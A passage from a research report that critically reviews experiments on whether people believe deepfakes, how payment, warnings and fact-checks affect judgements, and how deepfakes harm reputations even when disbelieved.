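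Payment reduced partisan differences by 34% at the lower stake and 22% at the higher one. The two experiments used different survey platforms, so this doesn't show that bigger payments work less well. Averaging the published figures for messages that did and didn't suit people's politics shows that belief in the false messages fell from 39% to 34% in the first experiment and from 36% to 34% in the second. Most people who endorsed a new falsehood without payment would apparently have endorsed it even if paid for correct answers. At the higher stake, participants' remaining bias cost them an average of $7.20 each.

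A third experiment tested whether people were guessing according to their politics when they were unsure. Participants neither gained nor lost money for calling a message false. In one version, they earned 50 cents for calling a message true if it was, and lost $1.50 if it wasn't. Participants who wanted to make money should therefore have called a message true only if they were more than 75% sure. Partisan differences were about 40% smaller than among unpaid participants, but still substantial. Stein and colleagues take this as evidence that many people were confident in their judgements. That seems right for most of them, though some may not have worked out the odds.

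### Payment and deepfakes

In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) tested whether paying people for correct answers helps them detect deepfakes. The videos are now old, but the design is still useful. Each of 210 people, most of them British, watched 16 ten-second clips and knew that half were deepfakes. A control group only judged the clips. An awareness group first read a warning about the harm deepfakes can do. In the paid group, the researchers picked one clip at random at the end and paid £3 if the participant had judged it correctly.

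| Group | People | Clips judged correctly (of 16) | Clips called authentic (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 74 | 9.11 | 11.00 |
| Awareness | 64 | 9.34 | 10.44 |
| Paid | 72 | 9.24 | 10.88 |

Average accuracy was 57.6%, and neither the money nor the warning made a significant difference. Köbis and colleagues concluded that people failed to spot deepfakes because they lacked the ability, not the motivation.

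They may be right, but payment was unlikely to make much difference in this experiment. More than three quarters of participants rated their motivation at six or seven out of seven, and the unpaid group was about as motivated as the others. The researchers also chose clips of unknown actors with no political content, so nobody had a partisan reason to give a false answer. Payment might affect answers more if the deepfake showed a presidential candidate.

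The groups were also small. Given the spread of scores, payment could have raised the average by as much as 0.7 clips without the experiment reliably detecting it. The first headline experiment found a gain of 0.6 out of 16, so the two studies don't really conflict.

Participants strongly tended to trust the clips. They called 67.4% of them authentic, and 14 people called every clip authentic. These percentages imply that participants caught about 40% of the deepfakes and mistook about 25% of the real clips for fakes. In 2025, Xue and colleagues found no such tendency with newer videos. People may have grown more suspicious as AI video became common, or the results may differ because the studies used different clips.

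Extra effort helps only if a fake contains a flaw that viewers can find. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined AI-made faces from five generators. Faces from StyleGAN3, an older generator, often had tiny oval or diamond-shaped patterns in the skin that were hard to see at normal size but clear under magnification. A bonus might persuade someone to zoom in, but that can't help if the image has no visible flaw or the viewer doesn't know where to look.

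In the same study, 524 people judged such faces, and training in what to look for improved their accuracy on faces from most of the generators. A test of 342 of them five months later found no significant decline in accuracy. So participants had missed some fakes they could learn to spot. If payment doesn't improve people's scores, it may be because they don't know how to check, even when the fake is detectable.

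*Closing the Motivation Gap* (Qian, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared paying people for correct answers with paying them to check pictures. The researchers taught most of the roughly 1,400 American participants to trace pictures with a reverse image search. The pictures were genuine, but half had misleading captions, so the experiment didn't test AI-generated fakes. Participants rated the accuracy of four posts, and the researchers scored how well they told accurate posts from misleading ones on a scale from −4 to 4. People who had the training but no reward averaged −0.04. Those who could earn money for correct answers did hardly any better, averaging 0.02, while those who earned it for running a search averaged 0.25.

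That is still a small gain. A week later, with no rewards, the people previously rewarded for correct answers did best. But they had already seen four of the six posts in this second test and received immediate feedback on their answers, so they may just have remembered which posts were misleading.

### How well people know their own limits

Paying for "don't know" only works if people recognise when they don't know. In the 2021 deepfake experiment, participants rated their chance of being right after each clip, and their average rating was about 78%, around 20 points above their accuracy. But the scale ran only from 50% to 100%, so anyone guessing who chose a number above 50% counted as overconfident, and nobody could offset this by choosing a number below 50%.

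At the end, participants also estimated how many of the 16 clips they had judged correctly, and earned 50p if their estimate was within one of the true number. They overestimated again, but the published statistics imply an average error of less than one clip. The ratings they gave after each clip would have implied an error of about three clips.

Xue and colleagues measured certainty on a scale from 0% to 100%. Average certainty was 63.7%, almost the same as average accuracy, and participants had predicted their own scores about as well before the test. But when they ranked themselves among 100 American adults, they placed themselves 12.8 places too high on average. This may overstate their overconfidence, because the researchers compared them only with other participants, and people who take online studies may be better at the task than most Americans.

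Predictions can be accurate on average even when individuals misjudge their own scores. The quarter of participants with the lowest scores got 45% of the videos right but had expected 59%, while the top quarter got 82% right and had expected only 64%. Luck explains some of this, because with only 18 videos each, some people of ordinary ability will land in the bottom quarter by chance, and their reasonable predictions will then look overconfident.

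Other recent studies do report overconfidence on average. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) found it with two sets of audiovisual deepfakes, but asked participants how confident they were only once per set, after they had finished judging it. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), a study of apparently just 24 people, participants were confident but correctly identified only 23% of the deepfakes of familiar people. The studies' questions and samples differ too much to give a single figure for how far people overrate themselves.

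### Objections to paid answers

Paid respondents may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Graham and Yair avoided this problem by having people bet on future events. Rathje and colleagues reply that few participants admitted to giving such answers, and that an appeal without money also made people more willing to accept true headlines from the other side. The appeal's effect was about 63% as large as the effect of payment. But the researchers also promised this group feedback on its accuracy, so its members too had some reason to guess what the researchers thought. People can't bet in the same way on whether an existing video is real unless both sides accept the same judge.

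If people do answer this way, payment makes partisan disagreement look smaller than it is. Stein and colleagues therefore treat the disagreement that remained after payment as a minimum.

Payment also gives people a reason to look up the answer. In 2004, Prior and colleagues gave respondents 60 seconds per question. In 2008, they allowed 45 seconds, then another 45 for anyone who hadn't answered. Excluding slow responses, or people with fast internet connections, did not significantly change the results. Respondents could not ask a chatbot then, however, and a time limit long enough to watch a video may also be long enough to check it. Checking a suspicious video is sensible, but it makes the survey a worse measure of what people already believed.

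Finally, nobody pays people to be accurate while they scroll through social media, and the rewards there may even favour inaccuracy. Another of the headline experiments paid some participants to predict which headlines members of their own party would like. Participants paid for both this and accuracy were worse at telling true headlines from false ones than those paid for accuracy alone. They also said they would share more news that suited their side than unpaid participants did.

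A paid test therefore shows roughly what people can do when they try, and it may overstate how well they judge political posts in daily life. For scams, though, a test with money at stake may be more realistic than one without, because a viewer who trusts a fake investment advert can lose far more than a £3 bonus.

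## Experiments that compare deepfakes with the same lie in text and audio

Rules aimed specifically at AI make the most sense if an AI-generated fake deceives more people than the same lie told without AI. To test whether it does, researchers can produce one false story as a video, an audio clip and a text, and randomly assign each participant to one version.

Many specialists expect video to be the most dangerous. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated the threat from different kinds of AI disinformation on a seven-point scale, giving video an average of 6.19, audio 5.91 and text 5.57, though they put text first for health. The word "deepfake" may encourage this view. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, and concluded that the term disproportionately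 influences what misuse they expect and which countermeasures get priority.

### An invented scandal in four formats

In autumn 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this on a representative sample of about 5,700 Americans (*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, 2025). A professional impersonator of the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren performed several invented scandals, scripted to sound like things a politician might say when she thought a nearby microphone was off. The researchers then worked with industry partners to turn the performances into deepfakes.

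Each respondent scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also included a scandal, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text headline or a comedy skit that made the impersonation obvious. Other feeds included a real attack advert against Warren, or nothing extra. Respondents rated the scandal's credibility on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted those who leaned towards "real" as deceived.

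Nieman Lab quotes the results from an early version of the paper, and WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024) gives later figures:

| Format | Average rating (1–5), early version | Deceived, early version | Deceived, later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 3.22 | 47% | 42% |
| Audio | 3.34 | 48% | 44% |
| Text | 3.30 | 43% | 42% |
| Skit | 2.57 | 30% | not given |

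In both versions, video was statistically no better at deceiving people than audio or text. The experiment was the same, but the headline estimate fell from "nearly 50%" of Americans to "over 40%".

The skit is a useful check on that estimate, because three in ten people who watched it leaned towards believing the scandal even though the clip showed an impersonator performing it. Some probably weren't paying attention, and others may have thought the skit was based on a real event. Either way, the 47% for the deepfake must include many people who would have leaned towards believing the scandal without a convincing fake.

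The deepfake also lowered Warren's rating by 4.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale, compared with seeing no fake. That was 2.9 points more than the text did, a difference that the early version treated as null. The margin of error on that difference is about 3.1 points, so the video could have done anything from slightly less damage than the text to six points more. The deepfake was not significantly more damaging than the attack advert, which campaigns have used for decades.

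### Level and difference

The 42% belief rate for the video estimates how many people would believe this particular scandal. It depends on how plausible the script is, how much people already dislike Warren and how carefully they answer. Only the difference in belief between formats, which was zero, shows what the deepfake added. A campaigner could truthfully report that a deepfake deceived more than 40% of Americans, but an ordinary headline deceived just as many.

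The level also depends on where researchers cut the scale. The answers in this table are invented, but they match the averages and the shares deceived in the early version:

| Who counts as deceived | Video | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who answered 5 | 19% | 17% |
| People who answered 4 or 5 | 47% | 43% |
| People who answered 3, 4 or 5 | 70% | 78% |
| Everyone except those who answered 1 | 86% | 92% |

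Depending on the cutoff for counting someone as deceived, a researcher could report that the same video deceived 19% of people or 86%. The cutoff has much less effect on the difference between video and text, but it does change which one is slightly ahead. Video leads at the stricter cutoffs and text at the looser ones. Something similar happened in the real data, where video deceived a higher share of people but text had the higher average. When the direction of a gap depends on the cutoff, the gap is probably too small to matter.

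Careless answers also distort the level more than the difference. Random assignment should put about as many careless people in the video group as in the text group, so they can't create a gap between them. They can shrink one, though. From the formula for survey errors at the start of this report:

reported difference = true difference × (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a text deceives 20% of people and a video deceives 30%. A survey that correctly identifies 90% of the deceived, but wrongly counts 10% of everyone else as deceived, will report 26% for the text and 34% for the video. If it wrongly counts 40% instead, it will report 50% and 55%. Those figures are too high to be useful estimates, and although the video still appears more deceptive, the gap is 5 points instead of 10. An inaccurate survey can therefore make formats look more alike than they are.

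Sample size also limits the comparison. If Barari and colleagues divided their sample evenly between the six groups, the gap between video and text has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The experiment is good evidence that deepfakes were not far more deceptive than headlines in 2020, but they could still have been slightly more deceptive.

### Real videos that people called fake

In a second experiment, the same respondents judged eight news videos, some real and some deepfakes. They got 55% right in the early version. Detection rates varied widely among the deepfakes. Only 21% of respondents caught a fake Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about tax in a debate, while 89% caught a fake Donald Trump announcing his resignation.

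Democrats and Republicans were about equally good at judging the deepfakes but disagreed about the real videos. According to WashU, 50% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats believed a genuine recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal to the Russian president. For a genuine clip of Trump urging caution about Covid-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. Barari and colleagues attributed these differences to party loyalty and concluded that deepfakes may erode trust in the media even if they are no more deceptive than other fakes.

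Loyalty may well play a part, but memory may also explain the pattern. The real clips had been in the news, and Republicans may have been more likely to remember the one that embarrassed Obama. Nobody could remember the deepfakes, because the researchers had just made them. Differences in what people had already seen would therefore affect only the real videos, even if loyalty had no influence. Asking respondents whether they recognised each clip would help to separate the two explanations.

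A later study shows that the 55% is a poor measure of the public's general ability. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, reused 12 of these clips with participants from the survey platform Prolific, who got about 84% right. These participants may have been more practised, and deepfakes were better known by then.

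### Deceived or uncertain

People who aren't deceived by a fake may still be unsure what to believe. Groh and colleagues cite a British experiment from 2020 that measured uncertainty separately from deception. It used a well-known video in which comedian Jordan Peele impersonates Obama, who appears to call Trump a crude name. In the full version, Peele then appears on screen and reveals the trick. The researchers randomly showed 2,005 people the full video or one of two shorter cuts without the reveal, and then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

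The last column of the table estimates how many would have said "yes" without a "don't know" option, if the people who didn't know had split evenly:

| Version | "Yes" | "No" | "Don't know" | "Yes" if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, no reveal | 15% | 50% | 35% | 32% |
| 26 seconds, no reveal | 16% | 47% | 37% | 35% |
| Full video with reveal | 17% | 56% | 28% | 31% |

Removing the reveal raised uncertainty by eight or nine points but did not increase the share of people deceived. A yes-or-no question would have doubled the apparent level of deception and made the 26-second cut, which only increased doubt, look four points more deceptive than the full video.

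The 17% who said "yes" after watching the reveal can't all have fallen for the fake. Some may have thought Obama had insulted Trump on another occasion. The word "ever" in the question also covered private remarks, so "don't know" was a sensible answer even for someone who had spotted the fake. Because everyone saw some version of the video, the experiment can't show how many people would have said "yes" without it.

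The researchers also argued that uncertainty lowers trust in news on social media. The shorter cuts made people 8.5 percentage points more likely to be uncertain, and uncertain people scored 0.175 points lower on a four-point scale of trust. Multiplying the two gives a tiny effect of 0.015 points. Even that may be too high, because the researchers randomly assigned only the videos, and the people who became uncertain may have differed from the rest in other ways.

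### How flaws in a video help viewers

If video is such persuasive evidence, it is puzzling that the Warren deepfake did no better than a headline. The experiments by Groh and colleagues, with 2,215 participants in total, suggest a reason. Participants judged whether speeches by Trump and Joe Biden were real or fabricated, in formats ranging from a bare transcript to video with sound. The table shows how often they were right in two of the experiments, the second of which used improved deepfakes with computer-generated voices:

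| Format | Original deepfakes | Improved deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

People judged videos most accurately because they could use how the politician looked and sounded as well as the words. But the advantage of video over transcripts fell from 29 points to 16 with the improved deepfakes. Some of that drop may be because only participants in the first experiment knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each one.

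A video may therefore persuade people who notice nothing wrong but make those who spot a flaw suspicious. Suppose a quarter of viewers notice a flaw and reject the video, while 56% of the others believe it. Overall, 42% believe the video. If 42% also believe the same claim in a headline, an experiment would find no difference between the two. If better software removed the flaws, belief in the video would rise to 56% while belief in the headline stayed at 42%. So a finding of no difference in 2020 doesn't guarantee that there is none today.

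In another of these experiments, Groh and colleagues combined real footage of the presidents with an actor's voice, and asked 206 people whether they were hearing the president or an actor. About 15% took the actor's voice for the president's when they only heard it, and about 25% did when they also saw the footage. The footage contained no visual fakery to notice, so the result gives an idea of how much a flawless picture can help a false voice convince people.

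### Whether the results still hold

The viewers tested by Shykula and colleagues did worse on recent fakes than on older ones, probably because today's generators make far fewer visible mistakes than those of 2020. Experiments since then should show whether video has become more convincing than text.

For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), Gillian Murphy and colleagues in Ireland asked a first-year student to make the most convincing deepfakes he could with easily available tools. They then gave 443 people an invented scandal about one of two politicians as text, audio or video, and asked whether they remembered the event rather than relying on credibility ratings. In *Beyond Credibility* (2025), Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler criticise deception research for often measuring only credibility and overlooking effects such as false beliefs.

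The researchers concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text. But *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of people falsely remembered the scandal after reading about it, 14% after an audio or video fake, and 25% after a better deepfake made with a paid service. If about 110 people saw each version, the gap between 6% and 14% could just about be due to chance, but the gap between 6% and 25% could not. The higher rate for the better deepfake is what we would expect if flaws had made the other video less convincing.

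The effects on voting were less consistent. The paid deepfake reduced people's willingness to vote for Simon Harris by 23%, and the audio version reduced it by 31%. For the other politician, Mary Lou McDonald, no format made a difference. When finally asked which stories were false, more than three quarters of participants identified the invented one, but 33% also called a true story fake.

A Utah Valley University study instead tested whether a deepfake persuades people as well as a real video. According to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026), 632 Americans said how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure, watched a real or AI-made speaker argue for or against it, and then answered again. Opinions changed by similar amounts after the real and fake videos. The videos could be equally effective and still persuade hardly anybody, although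 the headline of Washington City Paper's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* makes the result sound alarming. The study also can't show what video adds, because it had no text version for comparison.

Its clearest result is that almost 60% of those who saw a deepfake called it real, compared with 50% of those who saw a real video. These viewers had no useful ability to tell the two apart, so visible flaws can't have protected them. The other 50% of those who saw a real video either called it fake or were unsure, so the figure doesn't show how many called it fake.

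Two recent comparisons with text found no general advantage for images or video. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false stories about a missing airliner or the war in Ukraine as text, as AI-made still images or as real videos taken out of context. Video was more credible than text only for the Ukraine story, and that video was real footage rather than a deepfake. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with three written versions of a scenario about international relations. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the video did not produce the strongest emotional reactions. The experiment tested a research method rather than a lie, so it is only indirect evidence about deception.

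Viewers may also have become warier as fakes improved. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026) summarises a review of 24 publications with 33,801 participants. More recent studies tended to find AI-written falsehoods more credible, while scepticism towards visual ones had grown. Greater suspicion could offset some of the advantage a liar gets from better video, but it could also make people doubt real videos.

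The evidence that text can match video is therefore fairly good for the deepfakes of 2020 but uncertain for those of 2026. None of these newer studies repeats the Warren experiment using a current generator to fake a politician speaking aloud. Given the Irish results and the experiment with actors' voices, such a fake could plausibly now beat a headline by ten points or more.

### What one forced viewing leaves out

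All these experiments showed people the fake, whereas social media users choose what to watch. Researchers who studied unmanipulated videos, and whose work is discussed in Tech Policy Press, point out that video may attract more attention than text. Suppose 10,000 people scroll past a lie, which 5% would read as a headline and 15% would watch as a video, and 42% of those who read or watch it believe it. Then 210 people would believe the headline and 630 the video, but an experiment that made everyone read or watch the lie would find no difference.

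People also watch less carefully at home than in experiments. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva found in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* that people caught fewer deepfakes when the fakes were rare, the clips were brief, the picture quality was low or something else divided their attention. Most viewers also get no warning, as the Which? section explained. These conditions should increase belief in fake video more than in fake text, because text has no visual flaws to overlook.

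Repetition could also matter, since people may see a popular fake many times. PsyPost describes an experiment in which seeing a deepfake a second time further damaged a politician's reputation among Americans but did not make them more likely to believe it. Xue and colleagues found that people who were overconfident in their judgements were more willing to share the videos they had watched and more inclined to call them human-made. This is only a correlation, but fakes may spread further when the people they fool are confident in their judgements.

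Experiments also usually leave out the source, or choose one that favours text. A headline in an imitation news feed looks like the work of a news outlet. On a real platform, an anonymous account that only writes that missiles are hitting Tel Aviv has little credibility, whereas a video seems to be evidence in itself. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) reports that a former French ambassador to Israel shared a fake video of this kind in March 2026. Followers who trusted him had another reason to believe it.

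A fake's source can also make people reject it for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined 106 of the most-liked comments on an AI-generated recording of the Sudanese general al-Burhan, which an Israeli news presenter had posted. Of the commenters, 82.1% distrusted the post and 9.4% trusted it, but most of the distrust came from political disagreement, not from noticing the fake. Some commenters accepted the recording and rejected only the presenter's account of it. The most-liked comments aren't a representative sample of everyone who listened, so the 9.4% can't be used to estimate how many people the recording deceived.

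Finally, comparing one video with one text does not account for how cheaply a liar can now make the video. The Warren deepfakes required a professional impersonator and industry partners, but *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that such material has become easier to produce at scale. Shykula and colleagues needed between 3 and 33 minutes on one powerful chip to make a five-second clip with freely available models. Their 1,626 clips took about 440 hours of computing, or about 16 minutes each. If computing costs $3 an hour, each clip costs about 80 cents.

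Text was already almost free, so cheap video matters only if video has some advantage over text, such as attracting more attention or being more believable. If a video attracts three times as many people as a headline, as in the example above, low costs let anyone use that advantage as often as they like, even if each viewer is no more likely to believe a video than a headline.

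## Experiments on fakes that do harm without being believed

The experiments comparing video with text mostly counted how many people believed a lie. Other researchers tell people that a video is fake, then check whether it still changes their opinion of the person in it. The answer matters for disclosure laws, because a label can only prevent this kind of harm if viewers disregard what they know to be fake. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it.

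### A fake confession with a warning

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, two with Americans (175 and 275 people) and one with 223 people in the UK. The Americans watched a one-minute video of John Carter, an invented local official, who seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. An actor performed the confession, and the researchers swapped his face for another actor's to make the deepfake. A control group saw the real version with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. The British participants watched Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, confess to eating a burger.

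Depending on the experiment, people first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, a specific warning that this video was a deepfake, or no warning. They then rated whether the person was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". They also explained their answers in their own words. These are the results of the second experiment, which compared all the warnings:

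| Video | Warning | Guilt | Video is a deepfake | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 | 87% |
| Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 0.18 | 63% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47% |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Real | General | 1.49 | −0.18 | 82% |
| Real | Specific (false) | 1.29 | 0.97 | 66% |
| Confession covered by noise | None | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10% |

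The specific warning convinced most viewers that the deepfake was fake, yet they still rated Carter's guilt 0.9 points higher than the control group did. Without a warning, the gap was 2.4 points, so the warning removed nearly two thirds of the video's effect. Only 34 people saw the deepfake with this warning, and the remaining effect could be from 0.2 to 1.6 points.

The general warning didn't make people more likely to call the video a deepfake, but it lowered their guilt ratings almost as much as the specific one. A pollster who asked only whether the video was fake would have concluded that the general warning had no effect.

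An average could hide a split between people who accepted the warning and ignored the confession, and people who did the opposite. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore looked separately at warned viewers of the deepfake who said it was fake. The figures for the other warned viewers follow by subtraction:

| Experiment | Warned viewers | Number | Guilt | Judged guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
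| Bribe, first | Said it was fake | 52 | 0.87 | 54% |
| | Others | 23 | 0.87 | 52% |
| Bribe, second | Said it was fake | 47 | 0.43 | 45% |
| | Others | 27 | 1.11 | 74% |
| Burger | Said it was fake | 30 | 0.67 | 50% |
| | Others | 20 | 1.60 | 65% |

About half of the people who called the video fake still used it as evidence of guilt. In the first experiment, calling it fake made no difference to how guilty they thought Carter was. It seemed to make some difference in the other two, but the groups were small. Only the warnings were randomly assigned, so people who believed a warning may also have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

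The attention check may have exaggerated the effect. Viewers of the confession had to remember where Carter had hidden the money (in Jersey, according to the script in Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of the paper). Anyone who believed the warning and stopped listening would probably have failed the check and been excluded. The first experiment ended with 75 warned viewers and 100 people in the control group, so this may have happened fairly often. However, Spearing and colleagues excluded nobody from their first experiment about the hit-and-run, and warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than people who had seen no video.

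### Why a known fake might still influence people

People who say a video is fake may not be sure. The researchers apparently counted anyone who answered "maybe", "probably" or "definitely" as saying it was fake. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the confession is fake, and that Carter is 95% likely to be guilty if it is real and 20% likely if it is fake. She should put the chance that he is guilty at (0.4 × 95%) + (0.6 × 20%) = 50%, well above the 20% she would have given without the video.

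Many viewers seem to have doubted the warning. In the first experiment, only 42% of those who called the video fake gave the warning as a reason, while 62% mentioned something in the video itself, such as visual flaws. But doubt doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because in that experiment people who called the video fake thought Carter no less guilty than the other warned viewers did. Clark and Lewandowsky have published their data, so anyone could repeat the analysis with only the people who answered "definitely".

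People may also remember what a video showed but forget that it was fake. Weikmann and colleagues draw on a theory that people confuse the sources of their memories. Forgetting can't explain the Carter results, because people judged his guilt within minutes and said in the same questionnaire that the video was fake. Researchers would have to question them again weeks later to see whether forgetting adds to the effect.

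Some viewers may have thought the video was fake but its message was true, perhaps because they expect officials to take bribes. About one person in ten in the control group suspected Carter without hearing the confession. Nobody asked warned viewers how likely he was to be guilty if the video was fake, a question that would have tested this explanation directly.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning can leave a gap in a story. Viewers who discard the fake witness's accusation no longer know who was driving, so they may still blame the only person named. Researchers could test this by telling some viewers that the police had identified a different driver.

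Emotion may also contribute to the harm done by fakes that people don't believe. In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, people reacted to angry faces they presumed to be deepfakes much as they did to real ones, whereas smiles they presumed to be fake had less effect. This is only indirect evidence, because reacting to an angry face is very different from deciding whether somebody took a bribe.

Participants may have been answering questions about a story, which is harder to rule out. Most people would say that Hamlet's uncle is guilty of murder, although they know he never existed. Clark and Lewandowsky defend their method with a similar point about films, that few viewers would call a character innocent just because the film is fiction. But the comparison also works against them, because someone who calls a fictional character guilty doesn't hold a false belief about the world. Clark and Lewandowsky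 accept that putting a fake video inside an invented scenario may have confused people, though no participant's written explanation suggested that it had.

### Politicians whose reputations suffered

Experiments with real politicians avoid that problem. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, reports one such experiment. According to PsyPost, they surveyed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults three times within a week in 2021. Some participants watched a genuine speech and others a deepfake. The American deepfake showed the Democrat Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

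People found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of both politicians still fell. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, probably because opponents already rated the politicians about as low as they could. Watching the Pelosi video did not make Americans more sympathetic to the riot.

The drop in the politician's average rating could have come entirely from viewers who believed the fake. If 20% of viewers had believed it and lowered their rating by 25 points, the average would have fallen by five points even if everyone who saw through it had kept the same opinion. The best evidence against this explanation comes from a group who read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video. The fact-check made the deepfake even less believable but did not repair the politician's reputation. If believers had caused all the damage,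 reducing belief should have reduced the damage too, although a small improvement would be hard to detect.

The genuine speech may have improved the comparison group's opinion of the politician. If so, the gap between the two groups would overstate the harm done by the deepfake.

Fact-checks worked much better in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice damaged an innocent politician's reputation, but a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it. The two results may be compatible, because a fact-check can undo only the damage that depends on belief, and most people had already disbelieved the Pelosi and Buma videos.

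People can also reject a video but accept its claim. Weikmann and colleagues showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission: the original, a deepfake, a crude edit, or the original with a misleading caption. Viewers found the deepfake and the crude edit hardly credible, yet both left them with a false belief about her, and the deepfake also harmed her image. A poll measuring only whether viewers found the clips credible would have missed both effects.

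### Doubt about real recordings

Warnings about deepfakes can cause harm if they make people distrust genuine footage. The Tom Cruise experiment described earlier couldn't show whether they do, because its warned and unwarned groups answered different questions. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, asked everyone the same question and showed some of the warned people a genuine video.

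In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake version. A random half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning increased agreement that the video was a deepfake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale among people who saw the fake, and by 0.73 points among those who saw the real one. It made people more suspicious of both videos without helping them tell the two apart.

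The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the clip could have surprised them. The warning raised the share who agreed that the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. Acquiescence bias may explain some of the 24%, but not the increase, because people who did and didn't read the warning judged the same statement. Those who read the warning were also 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported abortion access.

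The warning therefore left people less well informed about a real politician, but a poll that counted only belief in fakes would have made them look harder to fool. One reservation is that the warning appeared directly above the clip, so readers could reasonably assume it referred to it. Most people learn about deepfakes from the news and may not see a politician's video until days later.

### Who benefits from the doubt

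Doubt about real recordings makes it easier for the people caught in them to dismiss them as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* points out that these people's supporters can also dismiss the evidence for them. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test how well such denials work. Politicians who falsely called a scandal report "misinformation" kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologised. The false claims worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

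An accusation can also come from somebody else. Hameleers and Marquart exposed people to claims that a genuine political video was misinformation or disinformation. The claims made the video less credible for three days, but did not change people's policy preferences. Extreme accusations were less believable than mild ones. Clark and Lewandowsky found that falsely warning people that the real confession was a deepfake lowered Carter's average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29, but a false warning had no clear effect on judgements of the vegan influencer.

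Sudan's civil war provides two cases from outside the laboratory. In one, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol blamed AI for an embarrassing recording that was genuine. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* examined 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement. People rejected his claim in 91.4% of them and accepted it in 1.9%. Many argued that AI couldn't yet imitate inside jokes or several people talking at once, which is a much weaker argument now.

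The other denial was more successful. Supporters of the Sudanese army claimed that the commander of the rival forces, known as Hemedti, was dead and that AI had produced all his later recordings. Independent analysts judged the recordings genuine, according to African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan*. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports, in which 378 people said they had seen a video of Hemedti after the rumour began. Of these, 52.6% believed it was real. The other 47.4% includes people who weren't sure, so it doesn't measure how many took real footage for a fake, and few people in a war can check such a video.

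Some people who call a recording fake may not mean it literally. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, an analysis of posts about the war in Ukraine, found people using "deepfake" as an insult for information they disliked. Pollsters who ask about genuine recordings should therefore expect some expressive responding, in which people call a recording fake to show that they dislike it.

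### Sexual deepfakes

Suppose a man makes a sexual deepfake video of a woman he works with and sends it to 50 people with a note saying that AI made it. All 50 know it is fake, so a survey of belief would find that it fooled nobody. The woman may still feel humiliated, receive abusive messages or dread going to work. She knows the video is fake too, but that doesn't help her, because he used her likeness without her consent and other people have seen it.

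Belief can increase the harm, for instance if an employer thinks the video is real. But we can't tell from a low level of belief how many people such videos have harmed, or how badly. A label also helps much less here than on a false political story, because the harm remains even when every viewer reads the label.

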